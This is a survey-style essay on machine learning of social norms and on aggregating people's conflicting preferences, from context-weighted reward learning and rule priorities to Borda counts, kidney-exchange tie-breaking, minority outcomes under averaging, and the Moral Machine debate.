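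The lower end of the interval measures support for the norm, and the upper end falls with evidence against it. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the learner weights each new answer by 0.1 and its previous estimate by 0.9. If one person says that running is allowed in a library, the interval becomes 0.1 to 1. If the next person says it isn't, the interval becomes 0.09 to 0.9. After 30 answers, the interval is about 0.04 wide, whether or not people agreed.

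The width of the interval therefore shows how much evidence there is, and its middle shows roughly what fraction of people said yes. If the interval for talking in a library is narrow and centred on 0.5, we can't tell from it whether people disagree or whether some pictured a whisper and others a phone call.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's judgments about a library and a jogging path. The two scenes shared four of their six actions, including running and sitting. The algorithm learned which actions people considered permissible in each scene from the answers of 30 people per scene. For example, it learned that people considered running permissible on the path but not in the library.

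The answers came from a larger study of how far permissions depend on the scene. When people typed what one is allowed to do in eight pictured scenes, only 5 of the 56 most common permissions appeared for more than one scene. But when other people judged whether listed actions were permitted, they accepted 97.2% of the actions that came from the same scene and 66.1% of those that came from other scenes. As with the prescriptions in Malle and colleagues' studies, people recognised more norms than they listed. A robot therefore has less to relearn in each new place than the typed lists suggest, although the acceptance rate for actions from other scenes varied, with 75% for the jogging path and 43% for the library.

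This format can represent norms that don't apply in some places, but its numbers measure evidence and agreement, not violation costs.

Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, learn weights that change with the context. Their method uses demonstrations to learn a separate reward function $R_k$ for each norm, and one for the task. A neural network takes the state $s$ and the context $c$ and gives each reward function an activation score $\phi_k(s,c)$. The scores add up to 1, and the agent can act on the weighted sum

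$$R(s,c) = \sum_k \phi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

or on the reward with the highest score alone. In the care home, the score for privacy might be 0.7 by day and 0.1 at night. A low score could mean that the norm hardly matters at night or that it doesn't apply at all, so the method doesn't distinguish these explanations unless the demonstrations do.

The method's main advantage is speed. In one simulation, a robot waiter crosses a room of 225 squares to the kitchen and should serve guests who want something while avoiding those who don't. With five guests, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of needs. An ordinary planner that included these combinations in its states would have 32 times as many states. Each step of the calculation would take 1,024 times as much work, because the work grows with the square of the number of states. Guo and colleagues instead use one reward function per guest and one for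 the kitchen, which multiplies the work by six.

The new method and an older one, Bayesian IRL, both learned to serve five guests. In a harder simulation, a supply car had to reach a marathon runner who stopped for a break but stay away from one who was only passing through. With five supply points and 500 simulated demonstrations, the new method learned to help and seldom interrupted. Bayesian IRL was worse at helping but faster per step at the sizes tested.

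The speed comes from assuming that the agent's actions do not affect the context. That is reasonable for the weather but often false for the contexts that norms depend on. For example, a robot that knocks at night wakes the resident, and walking in may be acceptable while the resident is asleep but not once they are awake. A planner that treats waking as independent of the knock would leave out the main reason not to knock.

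### Rules that give way to later rules

Symplex, Deane and Ray's system for learning readable rules from experts, handles context by adding rules. It follows the usual ICRL loop, but it generalises from actions that the planner takes but experts avoid to a logical rule, such as "leaving the road is invalid". It then penalises every action that the rule covers. Rules learned more recently carry larger penalties.

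In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations in which the experts left the road to get round a pothole. Under a hard constraint against leaving the road, the car could not get past. Symplex learned a new rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road. The car then left the road to get round the pothole and continued to its goal.

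The road rule has no exception for potholes, so leaving the road is still penalised, but the penalty for hitting the pothole is larger. The car therefore has a reason to keep its detour short, and the sizes of the penalties matter. If the penalty is 5 for each step off the road and 8 for hitting the pothole, a two-step detour adds up to 10, and the car should drive into the pothole even though the newer rule has the larger penalty.

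Deane and Ray also describe how a person could intervene when the system first proposes the road rule and direct it to a version that allows for potholes. This would be a true exception, because leaving the road near a pothole would have no violation cost. The detour's length would then matter only because of the time it took.

### Should the latest lesson prevail?

*Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a successor to Symplex that also weights rules by the order in which it learns them, so later rules can override earlier ones. This lets a system keep learning when experts reveal new exceptions. But if the car had trained first on the road with the pothole and only later learned to stay on the road, the road rule would carry the larger penalty, and the car might drive into the pothole. The priority would reflect the training order rather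 than what the experts valued, since the experts would have behaved identically in both cases.

Learning order is sometimes a reasonable guide to priority. Common situations usually come up before rare ones, so a learner tends to meet the general rule before its exceptions. If one drive in 100 involves a pothole, the first drive has a 99% chance of not involving one. Later evidence can also be better because people have changed their minds or corrected a mistake.

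Teachers, however, often start with what matters most. A care home would teach a robot not to drop residents before teaching it which cups to use at breakfast, and a system that ranked rules by recency would give the rule about cups priority. Lawyers avoid this by using several principles: a later law prevails over an earlier one, a specific law over a general one, and a higher authority's law over a lower authority's. A learner that kept its old demonstrations could also re-estimate all the penalties together whenever it added a rule, which would make the order of teaching irrelevant but take more computation.

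Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, combine recency with how specific an instruction is. Their system updates its model of a user's norms from what the user says. In their running example, Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records, marries, and then says that it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The assistant treats this as an exception and keeps everything else private. If Karli has said nothing about some information, it assumes that sharing is forbidden. When a permission and a prohibition conflict, the outcome depends on how much each covers:

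| What the prohibition covers | Example | Which instruction counts |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the permission | "You may share my prescriptions" and "Do not share my prescriptions" | The later one |
| Everything the permission covers, and more | "You must share my health conditions with my children" and "Do not share my medical records" | The later one |
| Only part of what the permission covers | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband about my prescriptions" | The prohibition |
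| Something that partly overlaps with the permission | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" | The prohibition, where they overlap |

Recency therefore decides only the first two kinds of conflict. Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never classify the same act as both permitted and forbidden. The rules also make privacy easier to tighten than to relax. If Karli forbids the assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later says that it may share her medical records, it still may not tell him about the prescriptions. This is a sensible precaution, because the assistant can tell him later but can't take the information back.

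The second row is more doubtful. If Karli tells the assistant to keep her children informed and a year later says not to share her medical records, the assistant stops telling the children. She may have meant that, or she may have been thinking of insurers and assumed the arrangement with her children would continue. If the assistant favoured the more specific instruction, it would keep them informed. It can't tell from her words alone which she meant, so it should ask.

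Olson and colleagues tested the rules in a chatbot, SocialBot, on 1,536 artificial dialogues. In each, one user stated two preferences and two norms, and another user then asked what the first one liked. SocialBot gave the correct reply every time, but the researchers had labelled the correct replies themselves. The result therefore shows that SocialBot carries out the rules reliably, not that users would agree with them. In one dialogue, Plato says not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that his preferences about juice may be shared. When Socrates asks, the reply labelled correct is "I can't say", though some people in Plato's position would have meant the second remark to include Socrates.

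The system also has no violation costs. It converts every obligation into a permission, so "You must share my health conditions with my children" allows the assistant to tell them but gives it no reason to do so. If Karli collapsed and a paramedic asked which drugs she takes, an assistant built on these rules would refuse to answer because she never gave permission for that. To answer, it would need either a cost for breaching her privacy that it could weigh against the danger to her life, or an earlier answer from Karli about what to do in an emergency.

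## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

SocialBot follows one user's instructions at a time, but a robot in a care home serves many residents, who may want different things. To give it one set of priorities, designers need *aggregation*, any rule that combines many people's judgments into one priority order or set of weights. Researchers often aggregate without meaning to, by fitting one model to everybody's answers as if a single person had given them.

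### Noise, facts and values

Suppose an alarm goes off while a resident is in the bathroom, and 70% of residents say the robot should walk in. Everyone gives harm to a resident a cost of 100. At least three situations could produce this split:

- All residents have the same priorities and the same beliefs, but they find it a close call, and each of them would pick walking in 70% of the time.
- All residents give walking in a cost of 10. But 70% think one alarm in five is real, so waiting has an expected cost of 20, and 30% think one in twenty is real, so waiting costs 5.
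- All residents think one alarm in ten is real, so waiting costs 10. But 70% give walking in a cost of 2, and 30% give it a cost of 20.

A logistic model fitted to the pooled answers gives the same gap each time, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of walking in. It treats all three sources of disagreement as noise, but they call for different responses. If people are merely wavering, the robot should walk in. If they disagree about the alarm, someone should check the records. If the records show that one alarm in twenty is real, the robot should wait even though 70% said to walk in, because all residents agree on the costs and waiting has the lower expected cost. If people disagree about privacy, checking the records will not resolve the disagreement.

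Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, which includes all three situations. They prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted scores still rank the options by their average value. That condition is reasonable for slips, but not for two camps who disagree about privacy.

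Researchers can partly separate inconsistent answers, disagreements about facts and disagreements about values. Repeating a question shows how much each person's answers vary, and stating in the question how often the alarm is right removes much of the factual disagreement. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to concern values, though some people may not believe the stated figure.

### What a pooled model favours

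When a model ignores who is answering, it still combines people's views by a definite rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that its scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of option $a$ is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

where $n$ is the number of options and a comparison of $a$ with itself counts as one half. The proof is short. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each option equals the rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the option that wins more often gets the higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score.

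In one example, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and everyone values option C at 2. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and it has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for A. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, even though A wins by both majority vote and average value.

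This is not always a fault. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that a narrow majority likes and others strongly oppose. Many residents might want that from a shared robot. But people can also gain by lying. If some of the residents who prefer A, amounting to slightly more than a tenth of all residents, falsely ranked B below C, A would win.

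The winner can also depend on which other options the researcher included. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups that favour different options. When a third option makes up 2% of the alternatives in the comparisons, the fitted model ranks one group's favourite above the other's, and at 4% the order reverses. Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove this dependence.

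A better algorithm cannot recover people's average priorities from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half the residents think walking in is 3 units better than waiting, and the other half think it is 1 unit worse. On average, walking in is better by 1. If the first half instead thought it 1 unit better and the second half 3 units worse, waiting would be better by 1 on average. Both populations would split evenly when asked which is better, so nobody could tell from the answers which population the robot is serving.

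Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of one score. In the simpler version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A large $\sigma$ is a warning that something outside the data affects how people judge that option. They tested the idea on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When the model saw only one kind of judgment, the answers themselves explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores. When it saw both kinds without labels, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict between the two aims.

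They also tried scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A more flexible version of their model, scored in this cautious way, did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A care robot could use the same scoring to avoid actions that some residents find terrible. However, this scoring gives the most influence to whoever objects most strongly, and a wide distribution doesn't show whether people differ about facts or values.

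Keeping track of who gave which answer helps more. According to Halpern and colleagues, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of views in a population, but one cannot. If the data have to stay anonymous, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate the average preference from people's choices and how long they took to make them. This method relies on quick answers indicating strong preferences, which is not always true.

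### Pooled and varied priorities for kidney patients

Researchers have compared pooled and varied priorities in simulations of *kidney exchange*, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie, and Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgments to break the ties.

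In a first survey, 100 people said which patient characteristics should matter. They most often named age, health behaviours such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features make eight types of patient, and each participant judged all 28 pairs.

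Freedman and colleagues fitted one score per patient type to the pooled answers. A young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a young, healthy heavy drinker scored 0.10. An old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. They warn that these scores, too, do not measure how much more important it is to save one patient than another. They also never asked whether two patients of one type should come before three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties.

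Even so, the scores had a large effect. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. Without them, it matched every patient type at roughly the same rate, but with them it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The effect fell almost entirely on pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had blood type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps.

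In the follow-up *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objects that pooled scores always put the top type ahead of the young heavy drinker in a tie, although some participants preferred the drinker. The new version assumes each person has their own weights for age, drinking and cancer, and learns how these weights vary across the population. It considers each participant's 28 answers together, so it can distinguish lasting differences between people from one person's wavering. Whenever a patient and donor enter the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

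The version with varied weights also matched about 62% of patients. The pooled scores had matched almost every patient of the top type, and the varied weights still favoured the popular types, but less strongly. To measure how well each method satisfied people's preferences, Freedman used the randomly drawn weights to rank the patient types from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), then checked where the recipient's type ranked. The median was 3.24 for the varied weights, 3.66 for the pooled scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally.

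This comparison favours the new version by design, because Freedman graded the matches with the same weights the new version used to choose them. The more solid finding is that choosing between pooled and varied preferences changes who gets a kidney but not how many people do. Varied preferences have their own drawback, though, since two identical patients may fare differently because of a random draw.

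### Averaging people's weights

Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars fits a list of weights to each voter and then averages the lists. This has an advantage over fitting one list to everyone's pooled answers, because if each person's weights rank option X above option Y, the average weights do too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a weighted sum fitted to pooled answers can rank Y above X even when everyone prefers X, because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

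Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging treats a minority. In their model, everyone in the majority has the same list of weights, and so does everyone in the minority. Each list is an arrow of length 1, and a group prefers whichever option lies further in the direction of its arrow. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose arrows are at an angle of $\varphi$ degrees agree in a share

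$$\frac{180 - \varphi}{180}$$

of cases. At 90 degrees they agree half the time, and at 180 degrees never.

The machine follows the average arrow. Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population and its arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's. The average then has a component of 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, so it lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow. The machine goes against the majority in 23.2/180 of all cases, and the groups disagree in 90/180 of them. The minority therefore prevails in 23.2/90, or about 26%, of disputed cases.

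At 150 degrees, most of the minority's arrow points backwards along the majority's. That part shortens the average without turning it, and only the direction matters. The average is now 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority prevails in 18.8/150, or about 12.5%, of disputes. The minority's share shrinks as the groups grow further apart:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes in which a 30% minority prevails |
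|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The angle can exceed 90 degrees only if one group counts something in an option's favour and the other counts it against, such as saving pedestrians at the expense of passengers. If people agree that every norm is bad to break and differ only over how bad, all their weights are positive and the angle stays below 90 degrees. In this model, a 30% minority would then win at least about 26% of disputes, as long as everyone is honest.

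People might not report honestly, however. Feffer and colleagues treat reporting as a game in which each group can submit any arrow of length 1. A *pure-strategy equilibrium* is a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. The majority gets its way in every case at any such equilibrium. Because it has more weight, it can tilt its report just far enough to offset whatever the minority reports and bring the average back to its own true arrow. If the average were anywhere else, the majority could do better by changing its report, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

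In the 90-degree example, the minority cannot gain by misreporting. The majority reports an arrow tilted 25.4 degrees away from the minority's, which cancels the minority's sideways pull and reduces its share of disputes from 26% to zero. When the groups are almost directly opposed, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, so one side always has a reason to change its report. This starts at an angle of about 155 degrees between the groups for a 30% minority and about 125 degrees for a 45% minority.

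The model leaves out disagreement within groups and the fact that people answer dilemmas instead of submitting weights, both of which would make a precise tilt hard to achieve. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people need not coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. But among a million voters, nobody has much to gain from working out the best lie. The model also counts disputes equally regardless of what is at stake, and assumes they point equally often in every direction, which real disputes do not. Finally, the model gives everyone the same influence by making all arrows the same length. In a fitted model like Noothigattu and colleagues', people who answer more consistently get larger weights and pull the average further.

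### One dispute under six rules

Take the residents who disagreed about privacy. Harm costs 100, and walking in costs 2 according to 70 residents and 20 according to the other 30. One night the robot hears a thud from a bedroom, and nobody answers its knock. If the chance that someone is hurt is below 2%, everyone wants the robot to stay out, and above 20%, everyone wants it to go in. Between those figures, the result depends on the rule:

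| Rule | 5% chance of harm | 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average the cost of walking in | Stay out | Go in |
| Take the median cost | Go in | Go in |
| Hold a majority vote on each case | Go in | Go in |
| Follow a randomly drawn resident | Go in with probability 70% | Go in with probability 70% |
| Use each group's own priorities | Go in only if the room belongs to one of the 70 | Go in only if the room belongs to one of the 70 |
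| Discuss first | Depends on whose costs change | Depends on whose costs change |

The average cost of walking in is 7.4, so the robot goes in once the chance of harm exceeds 7.4%. This threshold depends on the choice of unit. If each resident had instead said how many times worse harm is than walking in, 70 residents would have answered 50 and the other 30 would have answered 5. The average is 36.5, and the robot would go in at 2.7%. Averaging costs also rewards exaggeration when the scale has no upper limit. If the 30 residents claimed a cost of 62, the average would rise to 20, their true cost, and the robot would always act as they prefer.

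The median is 2 whichever unit people use, and exaggerating would not move it. With a single trade-off like this one, the median also gives the same results as a majority vote on each case, but with several norms the two can differ. Suppose one resident gives privacy a cost of 3 and politeness a cost of 1, a second gives them 1 and 3, and a third gives them 1 and 1. The median of each cost is 1, so the robot would put the cost of breaking both norms at 2, and would break them to avoid another breach that everyone puts at 3. Yet two of the three residents put the cost of breaking both at 4 and think it is the worse choice. Feffer and colleagues add that in their two-group model, taking the median of each weight settles every dispute in the majority's favor, even if everyone is honest.

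Majority votes avoid that mistake, but a robot cannot hold a vote after every thud, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of residents prefer knocking again, then calling a nurse, then walking in. Another third prefer calling, then walking in, then knocking, and the rest prefer walking in, then knocking, then calling. Each option then loses to another by two to one. As a remedy, Halpern and colleagues describe a *maximal lottery*, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Here each option would have a one-in-three chance. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a training method based on this idea gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for users' average satisfaction, and that the usual methods give weaker guarantees. Votes also don't measure how much people care,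 so the 30 residents lose every dispute even though walking in matters ten times as much to them.

If the robot follows a randomly drawn resident in each dispute, the minority gets its way in exactly 30% of disputes and nobody has a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues note the standard objections, that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person drawn. The robot would also be unpredictable, entering a room one night and staying out the next for no reason the occupant could see. Drawing one resident permanently would fix that, but would carry a 30% risk of imposing the minority's view on everybody. Freedman's kidney algorithm is similar to this rule in that it draws new weights for every pair.

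For bedrooms, separate priorities are clearly the best of the six. The intrusion mostly affects the person inside, so the robot can respect one resident's wish for privacy without imposing it on the others. This does not work when two residents with different views share a room. Nor can a car on a public road follow only its owner's priorities, because other people on the road also bear the risk.

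Discussion can be combined with any of the other rules, and Feffer and colleagues recommend more of it. The 30 residents might turn out to object to the robot's camera and not to its presence. If switching the camera off reduced their cost to 4, everyone would agree at both 5% and 10%, and only cases between 2% and 4% would remain in dispute. Discussion is most likely to help when people disagree about facts or have overlooked an option. If the 30 simply care more about privacy, the home will still need another rule.

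### Learning the priorities of groups

Learning separate priorities for different groups requires a way to find the groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people in a society agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Their method learns one shared measure of each value and several sets of weights. It assigns each person to the set that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It looks for sets that fit their members well but differ clearly from one another.

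They applied it to 388 Swiss rail travellers, who had each made nine choices between two routes. One set of weights for time, cost and comfort predicted 80.7% of an average traveller's choices, and three sets predicted 84.5%, or about one more correct prediction for every three travellers. The largest group, about 262 travellers, cared mostly about comfort. About 88 cared mostly about time and 38 about cost.

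These groups may differ in the kinds of trips they took rather than in their values. Business trips made up 23% of the journeys in the group that cared about time, against 9% overall, and the group that cared about cost had twice the usual share of shopping trips. The same person might belong to one group on Monday and another on Saturday, in which case the method has found a difference in context, not a disagreement. The weight on comfort is also doubtful. The researchers defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains. When the two conflicted, as they did in 28% of cases, the model determined which route counted as more comfortable, so the weight could reflect choices that people made for other reasons.

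Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to step-by-step decisions in an MDP and learn a policy for each group. One test used 15 simulated firefighters with five different balances between following best practice and saving lives above all else. The method usually found four groups and correctly predicted 96.8% of new comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. In a driving test with 14 different sets of weights, it found four to six groups and predicted 90.8%, compared with 89.0%. Merging similar people reduced accuracy only slightly, but it could absorb a small group with unusual priorities into a larger one.

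The simulated people all agreed on what the values meant, but residents of a care home may not. Two residents could give privacy the same weight and still disagree about whether looking in through an open door violates it. If researchers assume that both mean the same thing by privacy, they might infer that one cares less about it. Before estimating anyone's weights, researchers should therefore ask residents which acts they think break the norm.

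## Whether majority lay judgment should set machines' priorities

When a care home asks its residents how much privacy matters, it has already decided that they should set the robot's priorities, and not a nurse, a lawyer or a philosopher. If it then adopts whatever most of them ticked on a questionnaire, it has made two further decisions. The proposal that majority lay judgment should set machines' priorities likewise combines three claims:

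- Lay people should decide, not experts.
- The majority should prevail, not each group in its own affairs or a person drawn by lot.
- People's first judgments should count, not the ones they would reach after learning the facts and hearing objections.

One can accept any of these without the others. For example, a citizens' jury consists of lay people, but they may hear evidence for days before they answer. A panel of philosophers could take five minutes to decide a question by majority vote.

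Noothigattu and colleagues come closest to accepting all three. Their system for self-driving cars relies on visitors' quick choices on the Moral Machine website and decides much as a vote would, though only where no law settles the matter. Awad and colleagues, who ran the website, claimed less, offering the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and young lives as "building blocks" for a discussion and accepting that policymakers might reject them. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Awad and colleagues also thought that ethicists' advice would be useless if it strayed too far from what lay people think.

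### Lay people or experts?

The best argument against letting experts in ethics set the priorities is that they disagree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, take the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Utilitarians, who want to do the most good, think we must divert it, while some philosophers who put duties first think we must not. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin, which gives each of the six the same chance of surviving. An official who chose which expert to consult could therefore get any of these answers.

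Philosophers' intuitions, like other people's, shift with the wording of a case. Hölzer (2025) recounts in *Enter Technico* that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert the trolley but had abandoned that view by 2008.

If nobody has proven moral expertise, it seems unfair for a few people to impose their views on everyone else. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification for following society's views, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that an AI's programmers have no special claim to a bigger say. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, also want a variety of stakeholders to have a say in how AI systems behave. They recommend combining these views consistently by using social choice theory, which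 studies how groups turn individual views into decisions. Halpern and colleagues add that the theory makes the moral assumptions behind each way of combining views explicit, so people can compare them.

Critics reply that what people prefer does not settle what is right. The philosopher Hubert Etienne, in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calls the Moral Machine's approach "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation". Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's creators: find out what the public prefers, announce that the public accepts it, treat that acceptance as moral permission, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. The third step is the weak one, because the public can accept something that is wrong. Savulescu and colleagues point out that almost everyone once accepted the subordination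 of women, and that no majority, however large, could justify a car that spared members of its own ethnic group first.

Awad and colleagues never took that third step in the form Harris gives it, and a defender of lay judgment doesn't need it. A parliament can pass a foolish law that is still legitimate, because voters chose its members and can replace them. This procedural argument supports giving the public a role in the decision, but it doesn't show that the public is right. It gives little support to setting priorities from the answers of website visitors who selected themselves, did not know they were making rules for machines, and cannot repeal the result. Etienne warns that computational social choice is a danger to democracies. That concern is serious if designers put survey results straight into machines, but much weaker if legislators read the results before they vote.

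A more practical argument is that people won't use machines whose priorities they reject. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a morally perfect rule that keeps people from buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Savulescu and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a study with about 2,000 responses in which 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. But willingness to buy, on a scale up to 100, was 19 for a car that would sacrifice its owner and 50 for one that would protect the owner and their family. Participants also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives.

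These answers show that acceptance and majority judgment can conflict. A manufacturer that wanted sales would protect the passengers, which is not what most people thought cars should do. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that neither the market nor individual owners should set the priorities, and that governments could use incentives or even compulsion to get people into the more ethical cars. If that works, lower sales would not be a reason to abandon a good rule.

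### When a crowd is wiser than its members

The arguments so far would give lay people a say even if their judgment were poor. Another argument is that a large group judges well because its members' errors cancel out. The classic version is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, from 1785. Suppose that $n$ people, an odd number, choose between two options, one of which is right, and that each person picks the right one with probability $p$. The chance that the majority is right is

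$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time, which few experts could match.

The theorem assumes that there is a right answer, that people vote for what they think it is, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people gives the right answer about 2% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

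Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that 70% of people get the right answer on 80% of questions, but a shared prejudice misleads 90% of them on the rest. The average person is then right 58% of the time. The majority of a large crowd is right on 80% of questions, and adding more voters will not help with the others. One expert who is right 85% of the time would do better. The Moral Machine's millions of answers therefore average out random errors but not a bias that most visitors share.

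Baum finds a tension between this argument and the procedural one. To say that crowds get better results, we need a standard of what is better. Using the crowd's own view would make the argument circular, so the standard has to come from some other moral view, which is what the procedural argument was meant to avoid imposing. As a defender could point out, the theorem requires only that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it. But someone who doesn't know the right answers can't check whether people are right more than half the time. Researchers can check this for a question such as how many smoke alarms are false, but not for whether a young life should come before an old one, so on the second question the theorem gives no reason to trust either the majority or its critics.

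### Rules that a majority may not change

The strongest objection to majority rule is that it can shut out minorities. Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging judgments can let a minority win less than its proportional share of disputes, and an outright majority vote can leave it winning none. This is tolerable when the dispute is about where to put the furniture, but much less so when it is about whom a car should hit, particularly if the majority favours people like itself.

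Many legal systems therefore do not allow some matters to be decided by vote. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included judges, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report set out 20 rules, and in August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

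Some of the rules match the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors. A car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. But in an unavoidable accident, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. That excludes the visitors' strong preference for the young, and presumably their preference for people of high status. The rules also forbid those who create traffic risks to sacrifice uninvolved people.

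The commission prohibits "offsetting" victims, meaning that a car may not kill one person to save several, but it thinks that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The distinction depends on when the decision is made. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006, in a case about the Aviation Security Act, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. When engineers program a car, however, nobody knows who the victims will be. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand.

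Suppose six people will be in a crash, five on one side and one on the other, and none of them knows which side they will be on. Each has a 1-in-6 chance of dying if the car spares the larger group, a 5-in-6 chance if it spares the single person, and a 1-in-2 chance if it decides by coin toss. All six should want the car to spare the larger group. But the commission requires the programming to lower the risk to every road user equally, and sparing the larger group will not always do that. Someone who always walks alone would never be spared when such a car had to choose between them and several other people.

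The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them it can save. The experts thus reached firm conclusions about personal features but not about numbers, where the public's view is clearer. Two members also worked for car manufacturers, so the panel was not disinterested. Its rules have authority mainly because they follow from constitutional principles that Germans can debate and courts can apply, and less because experts wrote them.

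A majority can still decide plenty under rights of this kind. A care home could let its residents vote on how long the robot waits after it knocks, but not on whether it may skip knocking for residents with dementia. A ban on using personal features such as age can also work as a hard constraint, because a machine can always ignore them.

### Judging a single crash or a general policy

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged one crash at a time. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that this guarantees wrong answers, because an algorithm is a policy that applies to everybody, not one person's decision. Judging such a policy requires asking what the world would be like if every car followed it.

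Jaques gives the example of a supermarket car park. If every car swerved to spare children at the expense of the old, children could run about safely, but old people would no longer dare to go shopping. Other rules fail in similar ways. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars spared only those who crossed legally, people would be killed for jaywalking.

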